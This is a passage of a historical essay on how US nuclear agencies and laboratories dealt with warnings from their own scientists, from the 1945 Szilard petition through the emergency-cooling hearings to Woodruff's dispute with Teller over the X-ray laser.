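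Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the panel answered a different question from the one Franck's committee had raised. The committee wanted a demonstration for the Allies, to improve the chances of controlling nuclear weapons after the war. The panel considered a demonstration for the Japanese government, to make it surrender. Von Hippel and Yoshida think an explosion over a forest near Tokyo might have worked as well as the attacks on two distant cities. They accept that nobody can know, and no calculation like Bethe's could settle the matter.

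Stimson's advisers therefore did hear the Chicago scientists' view, although they had recommended the attack ten days before the report was finished. The army kept the report secret from the public until after the war. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) discusses passages that censors removed before the report was published in 1946.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard then tried to reach President Truman directly. In 1939, before the project existed, he had helped alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb through a letter that Albert Einstein signed. Now he was an employee on a secret military project and was expected to go through his superiors to reach the president.

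Szilard's first version, dated 3 July and reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures in Chicago, but he never submitted it. To win more support, he wrote a milder version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic bomb was tested in New Mexico. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people signed, including Szilard, research assistants, a technician, an assistant director and the eminent physicist Eugene Wigner. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

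Szilard also sent the first version of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded them that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes. Teller, who had raised the alarm about the atmosphere, wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945) that he had "decided to do nothing" and that no amount of "fiddling with politics" would save their souls. He later said he had also refused to help because Oppenheimer had told him that scientists should not use their prestige to make political pronouncements. Oppenheimer did not allow the petition to circulate at Los Alamos, so most of the people building the bomb had no chance to sign it.

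The Chicago petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The army had issued the order to drop the bombs on 25 July, and the first fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. Truman might well have rejected the petition, since Stimson's advisers had already considered similar arguments, but Groves's delay meant Truman never had to answer it. The petition's treatment fits the definition of suppression better than the Franck Report's does.

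Groves was also looking for evidence against Szilard. In a letter published as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he asked Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had discussed with him in 1943, explaining that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation" over security. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", though he had complained that the Americans took compartmentalization too far. The historian Gene Dannen, who published the letters, thinks Groves hoped to prosecute Szilard under the Espionage Act. The timing is suspicious, but the petition cannot have been Groves's only motive, because he had disliked and distrusted Szilard for years.

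The evidence about the other signers is weaker. In the government's files, Dannen found two undated lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the lists do not show that anyone lost a job for signing, and many people left the project when the war ended.

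### What the other scientists thought

At Compton's suggestion, Farrington Daniels, another senior figure at the Chicago laboratory, polled its scientists in July. Section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, who put a number in an envelope. Daniels then collected and destroyed the copies. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945), he reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the staff eligible:

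| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make only a public experimental demonstration | 16 | 11% |
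| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

(The memorandum dates the vote to Thursday, 18 July, which was a Wednesday. Historians usually give 12 July.)

Both sides could cite this result in their favour. About 85% chose something other than immediate use in the most militarily effective way, but 61% accepted some military use in Japan as the first step. The most popular option, a "military demonstration", was also the vaguest, since it might mean bombing an isolated naval base or bombing a city and then pausing. The poll shows that others shared Szilard's concerns, though outright opposition to military use was a minority view even in Chicago.

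Nobody ran a comparable poll at Los Alamos, where the staff were racing to finish the bomb. The best-known dissenter there was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained that he had joined only because Germany might build a bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false, and the authorities let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He told his colleagues he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

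Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. His departure is a clear case of exit without voice, in Hirschman's terms. The project lost a critic, and because he had to keep silent about his reasons, the people most likely to share them did not hear them from him.

### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

After the war, Congress handed the weapons programme to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, with a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers whose first chairman was Oppenheimer. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others pressed for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The Commission asked the committee for its opinion.

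The committee met on 29 and 30 October and consulted diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Seaborg was in Europe, but the eight members present unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, while supporting more work on atomic weapons. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, so its case did not depend on the weapon being impossible. Six members, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build it, because a bomb of unlimited power was a threat to whole populations. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to ask other countries to pledge not to develop it either.

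The General Advisory Committee also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union developed a hydrogen bomb, and concluded that the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Critics thought the committee badly underestimated the political and military effect of a Soviet monopoly.

The objection reached Truman, getting much further than Szilard's. The commissioners, who were divided, sent him the advice with a memorandum that appears in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. They described a weapon that could destroy 100 square miles or more and told him that the Commission could not settle the question itself. The committee reviewed its position in December and did not change it. The Joint Chiefs and several influential members of Congress favoured the bomb, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue.

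Truman overruled the committee, but nobody had stopped it from presenting its objections. The public, however, could not read the committee's report until 1974, and Truman's order restricted what government scientists could say about the bomb. When *Scientific American* printed an article by Bethe in April 1950, the Commission objected to technical passages and had about 3,000 copies burned, although Bethe said the information was already public.

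The hydrogen bomb design under discussion in 1949 did not work, because deuterium proved much harder to ignite than Teller had expected. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different method in 1951, and Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition to developing it. The first test followed in 1952, within the committee's five-year estimate. Teller's campaign for a second weapons laboratory led to the founding of Livermore the same year. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, reviewed the episode in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and judged that the committee was basically correct and that the United States could have waited without serious danger. This conclusion depends on how quickly the Soviet Union would have moved, and York had information that nobody had in 1949.

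### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with a security clearance, which the Commission suspended in December 1953. Nichols, the officer who had forwarded Szilard's petition, was now the Commission's general manager and signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, and false statements he had made to security officers in 1943. But Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb both before and after Truman's decision.

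A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result four to one in late June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The commission's majority relied on his character and associations, and denied holding his opinions against him.

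That denial is hard to accept under Martin's double-standard test, because the Commission had reviewed much of the same history in 1947 and let Oppenheimer keep his clearance. The hydrogen bomb dispute came later, as did his feud with Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, who had supported the bomb and pushed the case forward. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, so the charges had some substance, but his advice very probably helped bring them about. In 2022 the Department of Energy, the Commission's successor, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

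The surviving documents do not show how far fear after the Oppenheimer hearing changed anyone's advice, though people often assume that it silenced later advisers. The fear was reasonable. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, warned the board that it appeared to be trying a man for his opinions. The General Advisory Committee met on 27 to 29 May 1954, as the board was delivering its verdict, and the committee's report of 3 June (1954) records that all but one member attended. Its chairman, Rabi, had opposed the Super in 1949 and had just testified for Oppenheimer. The committee also gave Strauss a statement supporting the weapons tests (1954). This could suggest new caution, but its members had also backed work on atomic weapons in 1949.

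Other advisers continued to disagree. Bethe and Rabi served on President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee from 1957 and argued there for a nuclear test ban, which Teller and Strauss opposed. But Bethe and Rabi were famous, had kept their clearances, and had university posts to return to. A junior weapons designer had neither their standing nor their job security, and anyone who stopped objecting after 1954 would have left no record of it.

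## How did the Atomic Energy Commission treat its own scientists' warnings about radiation and reactors?

In 1954, the year the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the loss of Oppenheimer's clearance, a new Atomic Energy Act opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Commission the new job of both promoting and regulating the industry. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes the Commission as becoming a subsidizer and publicist as well as an inspector and enforcer. Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the regulatory work, though he had full access to the records and control of his own conclusions.

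The Commission also paid for much of the research on nuclear hazards. In 1969 it had about 7,200 employees, while its contractors employed about 125,000, including the staff of Livermore and Oak Ridge. Milton Shaw headed the division responsible for the Commission's reactor safety research and was also in charge of developing new reactors. A scientist who found a danger therefore had to report it to an office whose own projects the finding might delay. In Congress, a single powerful committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the Commission, and its leading member, Chet Holifield, strongly supported nuclear power.

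### Seventeen thousand cancers a year

In 1963 the Commission set up a programme at Livermore to study how radioactive fallout affects health. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, headed the programme. He had done his doctorate under Glenn Seaborg, who was one of the seven scientists who signed the Franck Report and by 1963 chaired the Commission. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist and former student of Gofman's, led a group in the programme.

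Their dispute with the Commission began with a 1969 claim by the physicist Ernest Sternglass that fallout from weapons tests had killed about 375,000 American infants. Tamplin concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated at least a hundredfold, but that fallout might still have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, who directed the Commission's biology and medicine division, liked the rebuttal but wanted Tamplin to send his own estimates separately to a specialist journal. Tamplin refused and published them in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the Commission did not try to stop him.

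Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. At an engineering conference in San Francisco that October, they asked what would happen if every American received the highest average dose that federal rules permitted for the population, 0.17 rad a year. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and natural sources supply roughly 0.05 to 0.20 rad a year in most places.) Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, sets out their arithmetic:

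1. Thirty years at 0.17 rad a year adds up to about 5 rad.
2. They assumed that each rad raises the cancer rate by 1%, so 5 rad would raise it by 5%.
3. Americans developed about 280 cancers a year per 100,000 people, and 5% of 280 is 14.
4. Among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, that makes 14,000 extra cancers a year.

Gofman and Tamplin increased their total to account for young children, who are more sensitive to radiation. Calabrese gives the new total as 16,000, and Walker gives it as 17,000. Gofman and Tamplin later doubled the assumed risk per rad and raised their estimate to 32,000.

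Critics attacked two of Gofman and Tamplin's assumptions. The reliable human data came from doses of about 100 rad or more, and Gofman and Tamplin drew a straight line from there down to very small doses. They also assumed that radiation spread over many years did as much harm as the same amount received at once, but the Commission's staff replied that it seemed to do less.

The other disputed assumption was that everyone would receive 0.17 rad. The limit applied at the boundary of a nuclear plant, and most Americans lived far from one. Victor Bond of Brookhaven, another of the Commission's laboratories, complained of a "fictitious dose" given to a "fictitious population". Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the plants then operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year. Gofman and Tamplin had themselves said that the population was receiving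 far less than the permitted dose.

Their figure was thus an estimate of the harm the rules would allow. That is a reasonable thing to estimate for any safety limit, and especially for this one, because nobody had chosen it with cancer in mind. Calabrese traces the limit to a 1956 panel on genetic damage, which recommended that people receive no more than 10 rem of man-made radiation in 30 years. (For this purpose a rem is the same as a rad.) Medical radiation already accounted for about half of that, which left 5 rem over 30 years, or 0.17 a year. But Gofman sometimes went further and forecast what would actually happen. In March 1970 he predicted that the Commission would relax its standards and that cancer would rise by 30%.

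### What happened to Tamplin's staff

The commissioners considered requiring laboratory scientists to clear their public statements in advance. Seaborg and another commissioner, Clarence Larson, argued strongly against it, and the Commission decided to let other scientists answer Gofman and Tamplin.

Livermore's managers were less tolerant. Roger Batzel, an associate director, pressed Tamplin to revise a conference paper that called for a halt to nuclear plant construction. Gofman and Tamplin later claimed that Batzel had left little except "the prepositions and conjunctions". Walker considers the censorship indefensible but the claim exaggerated, since the paper Tamplin delivered still made his case forcefully.

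Meanwhile Gofman grew abusive, saying in public that Commission officials did not have "a shred of honesty" and accusing the nuclear industry's trade association of lying. Livermore's director, Michael May, told him to stop sending libellous letters or leave. The Commission's staff wrote a paper on the pros and cons of "definitive action" against the two men. Seaborg advised that firing them would be "very counterproductive" and that the Commission should answer them in open debate.

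In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff to transfers. Batzel replied that the whole laboratory's budget had shrunk, that seven of the eleven had moved by mutual agreement, and that the work of three others no longer justified support. The Commission added that the transfers hardly affected Tamplin's work on radiation limits, because he relied on published research.

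Walker finds this defence unconvincing and judges the cut "retaliatory in intent and effect". Tamplin lost far more than others did, and officials began to rate his work a low priority only after he criticized nuclear power. Walker could not establish who made the decision or whether the commissioners voted on it. Gofman was the more abusive of the two, yet he lost only two of his twelve staff. He did not consider that a reprisal, because other offices had lost as much or more.

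Walker also criticizes the two scientists, calling their cancer estimates "implausible" and saying they needlessly alarmed the public. His finding of retaliation carries extra weight because he was an official historian. His judgement of the estimates might reflect some sympathy for the regulators, but most radiation experts at the time agreed with it. Gofman and Tamplin eventually left Livermore, which Calabrese says had become "professionally inhospitable" to them.

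### The National Academy review and tighter limits

The government took up the scientists' concern, although they themselves fared less well. In January 1970 Robert Finch, the secretary of health and chairman of the Federal Radiation Council, promised a review of the risks, and the council asked the National Academy of Sciences to carry it out.

In November 1972 the Academy's committee, using the same straight-line assumption, estimated that exposing the whole population to 0.17 rad a year would cause about 6,000 cancer deaths annually (range 3,000 to 15,000). It also called the existing limit unnecessarily high, because the country could meet its needs with much less exposure. Gofman and Tamplin had counted cases, many of which are not fatal, so their original 17,000 was closer to the committee's figure than it looks, but their 32,000 was much further off. According to Calabrese, expert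 committees about a decade after the San Francisco paper put the risk at roughly a tenth of the two men's estimate. Calabrese, who opposes the straight-line model, regards the committee's endorsement of it as Gofman and Tamplin's most lasting influence, because the Environmental Protection Agency later applied the model to chemicals as well.

The Commission tightened its rules before the Academy had finished. Its regulatory staff had started work on lower limits before the public controversy, and their proposals went beyond the tenfold cut that Gofman and Tamplin first requested. In early 1970 the Joint Committee blocked the new numbers, so the Commission proposed only that plants keep releases "as low as practicable". In June 1971 the Commission overrode Holifield's objections and proposed numerical design targets. Under these targets, a person living at the edge of a plant would receive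 about 5 thousandths of a rem a year, 1% of the legal limit for an individual. Gofman was unimpressed because the old limits remained in force.

According to Walker, the Commission made the change because its staff believed it was right and affordable, the public had lost trust in the Commission, and its leaders feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first. He thinks Gofman and Tamplin also helped push the commissioners into defying the Joint Committee.

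### Would the emergency cooling work?

A second dispute concerned reactor accidents. The core of a large power reactor holds about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal rods, cooled by water under high pressure. If a main pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would still produce enough heat to melt the fuel. The emergency core cooling system has to refill the core with water within a minute or so. If this system failed, the molten fuel could burn through the steel reactor vessel and release radioactivity into the surroundings. In February 1971 the Commission adopted a general requirement for a system that would supply "abundant emergency core cooling", quoted in a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975).

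Engineers had designed these systems almost entirely from simplified computer calculations. The fullest account of what followed is by Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, who openly admired the Commission's challengers but quoted extensively from testimony and letters. They describe two sets of experiments that raised doubts:

- **Idaho.** In late 1970, researchers at the National Reactor Testing Station tried out emergency cooling on a small model. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was not realistic enough to show that a full-sized system would fail, but the computer programs had not predicted the result, and designers relied on such programs for real reactors.
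- **Oak Ridge.** Researchers heated fuel rods and found that they swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the peak temperature that the Commission later allowed. Swollen rods could block the channels through which the cooling water had to pass.

In June 1971 the Commission issued interim criteria that every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could meet. The same month it cancelled the Oak Ridge experiments. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, wrote, "We are astounded at your decision". Two of the Commission's own regulators, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had also objected, telling the task force drafting the criteria that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to base a licence on it.

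These doubts reached the public through outsiders. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had challenged the licence for a new reactor near Boston. Its main investigators were Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, and Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate. They visited Oak Ridge in November 1971 and were surprised that the scientists there largely agreed with them. Other groups were raising the same issue at other plants, and the Commission opened national hearings in January 1972.

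### What the witnesses could say

James Schlesinger, who had succeeded Seaborg as chairman, asked Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, to make sure his staff testified "fully and without reservation". But a Commission lawyer accidentally handed Ford a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy." The president of Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor for the Idaho safety research, warned that employees whose comments damaged relations with the Commission might lose their jobs.

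Several witnesses voiced their doubts only under questioning. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist who had worked on the Oak Ridge fuel rods, submitted a bland written statement. On the stand, he sharply criticized the interim criteria, said many colleagues shared his concerns, and read out 28 names. When a lawyer asked whether any task force member present could not personally support the official testimony, Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. Stephen Hanauer, the task force's chairman, disagreed with Lauben's objection but conceded that Lauben understood the technical point better than he did.

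The clearest evidence of suppression came from J. Curtis Haire, who managed the Idaho safety programme for Aerojet. He testified that Shaw's office reviewed his laboratory's reports and had forced Aerojet to remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice as a way to keep speculation out of the reports. Haire said that Shaw's office was trying to avoid questions from the public rather than disputing technical points, and that Shaw's deputy had essentially told him so.

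The Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that had been asking for more safety research since 1966, did not testify at the rule-making hearing. Primack and von Hippel report that the Commission ruled out its participation, but the committee had also asked to stay away. In a letter to Schlesinger, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it asked that the public receive its advice only in written consensus reports. Hanauer later admitted that the three members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the interim criteria. The consensus rule would have kept their individual views from the public even if nobody had wanted to silence them.

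Several critics changed jobs. Rosen lost his post as a branch chief in January 1972 and became an adviser. He said he had to "consider" the move a promotion, and he later left the Commission. Colmar requested a transfer. Haire moved to a post in "program development" after testifying, though officials denied that this was a reprisal. One of Weinberg's staff told Primack and von Hippel that Weinberg could protect people Shaw disliked only by moving them to work outside Shaw's control. The evidence of retaliation is weaker here than in Tamplin's case, but the moves took Rosen and Haire away from the subject they knew best.

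Kendall told the hearing that the laboratory experts knew more about cooling systems than he did, and that the difficulty was "that they are not heard". He could speak more freely than they could because he was a professor at MIT and did not depend on the Commission for his job. He and Ford had also raised much of the $200,000 they spent on their campaign, and environmental groups paid the rest.

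### The new cooling rule

In autumn 1972, before the hearings had ended, the Commission told its local licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with seventeen new plants.

In December 1973 the commission adopted final criteria close to those its regulators had recommended in their *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The criteria lowered the maximum temperature for the fuel rods' metal cladding from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. They also added a limit of 17% on how much of the cladding's thickness could oxidize, because oxidized cladding becomes brittle and can shatter. According to the *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, these limits were practical substitutes for the real aim of keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. They lasted for decades. In *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*,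 Hache and Chung (2001) went back to the hearing records to help interpret tests on newer types of fuel.

Most reactor manufacturers had wanted weaker criteria. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic", because engineers still lacked the experiments they needed to know whether the systems would work. Dixy Lee Ray, Schlesinger's successor, did more to address that lack in May 1973, when she took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, who resigned a few weeks later.

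Larger tests in Idaho, beginning in late 1978, showed that emergency cooling worked better than the licensing calculations had predicted. But the laboratory scientists had mainly argued that nobody had enough evidence to be sure that it would work, and in 1972 that was true. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not confirm the more alarming predictions, because the hearings had concentrated on large broken pipes. The accident instead involved a valve that stuck open and operators who misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency water.

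### Why did Alvin Weinberg lose his job?

Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge since 1955. In February 1972 he wrote to Schlesinger that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He also complained that the Commission had not properly involved its laboratories in drafting the interim criteria. By the end of the year he knew he was losing his job.

Most accounts connect Weinberg's removal to his concerns about reactor safety. Wadsworth (2008), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, writes that these growing concerns had put him at odds with the Commission, and that managers at Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge, told him in 1972 that they were firing him. Roberto and Nestor (2014), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, date the news to late 1972 and also mention his conflict with Holifield. The Physics Today obituary, *Alvin Martin Weinberg*, attributes his removal to his safety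 concerns alone. The Children's Museum of Oak Ridge instead blames the Nixon administration and gives the year as 1973, perhaps because he formally resigned that year.

Weinberg himself gave more than one explanation for his departure. According to Nick Touran's summary of Weinberg's memoir, *The First Nuclear Era*, an angry Holifield suggested that Weinberg's work on reactor safety meant it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg was shocked when he lost his job soon afterwards.

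In an interview for Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995), Weinberg described other quarrels. Shaw was determined to build a breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal, which would make more nuclear fuel than it used, while Weinberg preferred a design that used molten salt. Holifield was also furious about a plan to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory. Weinberg said that Shaw and Holifield "were out to get me fired", but that he had left "at an appropriate time".

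Safety was probably one reason for Weinberg's removal, but it is hard to separate from the others. The argument over breeders, for example, was partly about safety, since Weinberg thought molten-salt reactors were safer. These accounts seem to depend heavily on his own recollections, and none quotes a document in which Union Carbide or the Commission gave a reason.

Weinberg's career recovered well after his dismissal. He had a year's leave, ran a federal energy research office, and then directed a new energy institute that the Commission had helped to fund. In 1980 the Department of Energy gave him its Enrico Fermi Award. Rosen and Haire lacked his reputation and his friends in the Senate.

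### Splitting the agency

By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate its promotion from its regulation, as Weinberg had urged. That September Carl Hocevar, who had worked on the cooling calculations in Idaho, resigned publicly over reactor safety. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October. The Commission's two successors began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety rules, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and reactor and weapons development. The second agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

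The regulators no longer belonged to an agency that promoted the industry, and the Act gave them their own research office. A reactor expert at Oak Ridge could now take a concern to an agency that had no reactor programme to protect, but the expert still worked for a contractor whose main customer had one. Legal protection for nuclear whistleblowers came only in 1978. The split changed less for weapons scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore, because the new regulator had no authority over their work.

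## Could Livermore correct its own exaggerated claims about the X-ray laser?

A weapons designer at Livermore could take a complaint only to the laboratory's managers, the University of California, which ran the laboratory, or the Department of Energy, which paid for it, and not to the new nuclear regulator. In the 1980s Roy Woodruff, who directed Livermore's nuclear design work, complained that Edward Teller was making exaggerated claims to the government about a new weapon, the X-ray laser.

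Woodruff thought officials were making decisions about missile defence and arms control based on bad technical information. He was not warning of an accident, but a safety warning could face the same obstacle, a director who does not want the responsible expert to correct the record in writing.

### The weapon

The X-ray laser would have been a nuclear bomb in space, surrounded by thin rods. Radiation from the exploding bomb would excite the atoms in each rod, making the rod emit a beam of X-rays along its length just before the blast destroyed it. In a version leaked to *Aviation Week* in 1981, one bomb would power about 50 rods, each aimed at a different missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* compares this to pointing 50 pieces of uncooked spaghetti at 50 moving targets. An underground test in November 1980 indicated that a bomb could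 drive such a laser, but not that the beam could be bright and narrow enough to destroy a missile. In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his "Star Wars" missile defence programme, and Teller then pushed to put the X-ray laser at its centre.

### Two letters that Woodruff did not send

Another test succeeded on 16 December 1983. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reconstructed the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

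Woodruff drafted a correction letter on 28 December. He wanted to change the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", a weaker claim about how closely the results matched the predictions and how well physicists understood the laser. He also wanted to tell Keyworth that critical experiments had to come before engineering. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, who had pressed Arthur Tamplin to revise his paper on nuclear power, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misinterpret him.

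Teller defended himself by saying that the laser had worked, so the basic scientific question was answered and only "engineering" remained. But George Miller, who later took over Woodruff's job, told GAO during its 1987–88 review that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't.

Woodruff did reach Keyworth by other means, sending him and other officials a memorandum on the programme in January 1984 and meeting him briefly in February. The memorandum called for more experiments before anyone judged whether a weapon was feasible. But it also described two of Teller's three quantities as in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", so Woodruff and Teller disagreed about only one of the measurements.

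In 1984 theorists proposed Super-Excalibur, an X-ray laser whose beam would be far brighter than the target for Livermore's original design, Excalibur. Super-Excalibur existed mainly as calculations, and nobody had tried the concept in a nuclear test. On 28 December that year, Teller wrote about it to Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, and to Paul Nitze, a senior arms control negotiator. He told Nitze that one laser the size of an executive desk could "potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force", provided that the missiles rose within its field of view.

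In a reply to Nitze dated 31 January 1985, Woodruff wrote that Livermore had too little understanding and data to quantify this possibility. He called it "not impossible, but very unlikely" that the laboratory would ever develop a weapon close to Teller's description. He added that at current funding the laboratory could not reach even Excalibur's brightness that century. About $150 million a year for several years might make that brightness achievable, but a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars.

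Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send this letter either. He told GAO that he did not object to the comments about the laser, but that Woodruff should not ask Nitze for money because budget requests went through the Department of Energy. He also pointed out that Teller had qualified his claims with phrases such as "in principle". Woodruff could have removed the request for money, although the costs helped to show how far off the weapon was.

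Batzel suggested that Woodruff speak to Nitze. On 7 February Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours, going through Teller's letter in detail, and later said he had had ample opportunity to state his views. He left nothing in writing, so Nitze's files would have contained Teller's claims without Woodruff's answer. Woodruff did not write to McFarlane because he assumed Batzel would object again. In April Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist and Teller's protégé, briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey, but he gave his views to most of the others who received copies of the briefing.

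### What was wrong with the measurements

By then the test results were in doubt. Physicists at Los Alamos, Livermore's rival, warned that the device used to measure the beam's intensity was faulty, and an internal review at Livermore reached the same conclusion, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'*. The device's beryllium reflectors could give off their own light when radiation heated them, which could make the beam seem brighter than it was.

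Livermore's managers could have waited six months to a year for a new instrument, but they went ahead with a $30 million test. Thirty members of Congress had asked for the test to be delayed until the technical problems were fixed (Los Angeles Times, *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*). The Pentagon replied that there was "no reason to postpone" (Los Angeles Times, *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*).

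GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), a review for Congress, supported Livermore on several points. It found no "design flaw" as such, though its reasons remained classified, and saw no need to delay the test. The critics named in the press were participants in the programme or reviewers of it who generally supported it and did not doubt that the laser had worked. But GAO confirmed that past calculations of the laser's power had been inaccurate. Livermore had reconfigured some of its equipment, and in July 1985 it gave the SDI office revised figures to replace some it had presented in June. Some of what Wood told Casey in April had come from the uncorrected results.

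The disputed test, Goldstone, took place on 28 December 1985. Hecht reports that the beam was less bright than physicists had thought and that efforts to focus it failed.

Livermore corrected its figures within months, with help from another laboratory that understood the instruments. Teller's forecasts were harder to correct than measurements, which another instrument can check. The weapon existed mainly on paper, so nobody could test it, and people could defend almost any forecast about it as possible in principle.

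### Resignation and grievance

Woodruff asked for reassignment on 29 October 1985. The news came soon after an article in *Science* on the measurement problems, and *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* in the Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying that the events were "absolutely unconnected". That may have been literally true, since his quarrel was over Teller and Wood's claims, but newspaper readers did not learn of the quarrel.

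In April 1987 Woodruff filed a grievance with David Gardner, the president of the University of California. The Los Angeles Times described it that October in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*. Woodruff wrote that Batzel had promised to show him Teller's letters and to bring Wood's work into his programme, but had done neither. He argued that if he had stayed, he would have lent his credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. He had moved temporarily, at his own suggestion, to a unit that analysed intelligence on foreign weapons. Batzel had then downgraded him to "analyst", an entry-level job, and ordered that he receive no assignments that would give him visibility.

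If Woodruff's account is accurate, this was retaliation, but no published inquiry tested his account, and GAO agreed not to examine the grievance. Some later accounts confuse the order of events. FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, for example, describes a public critic of Star Wars who resigned after Livermore gave him a menial job. Woodruff resigned first, and his criticism became public only two years later, after someone posted a copy of the grievance to a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI. He called the release "totally inappropriate".

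The same group received a memo by Dennis Marino, a university employee relations official. Marino suggested advising Woodruff to "perfect" his complaint in a way that made it too cumbersome and bureaucratic to "sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*. He also recommended that Gardner call for a review, because that "would sell well". Marino treated the grievance as a publicity problem, but the memo doesn't show that anyone followed his advice.

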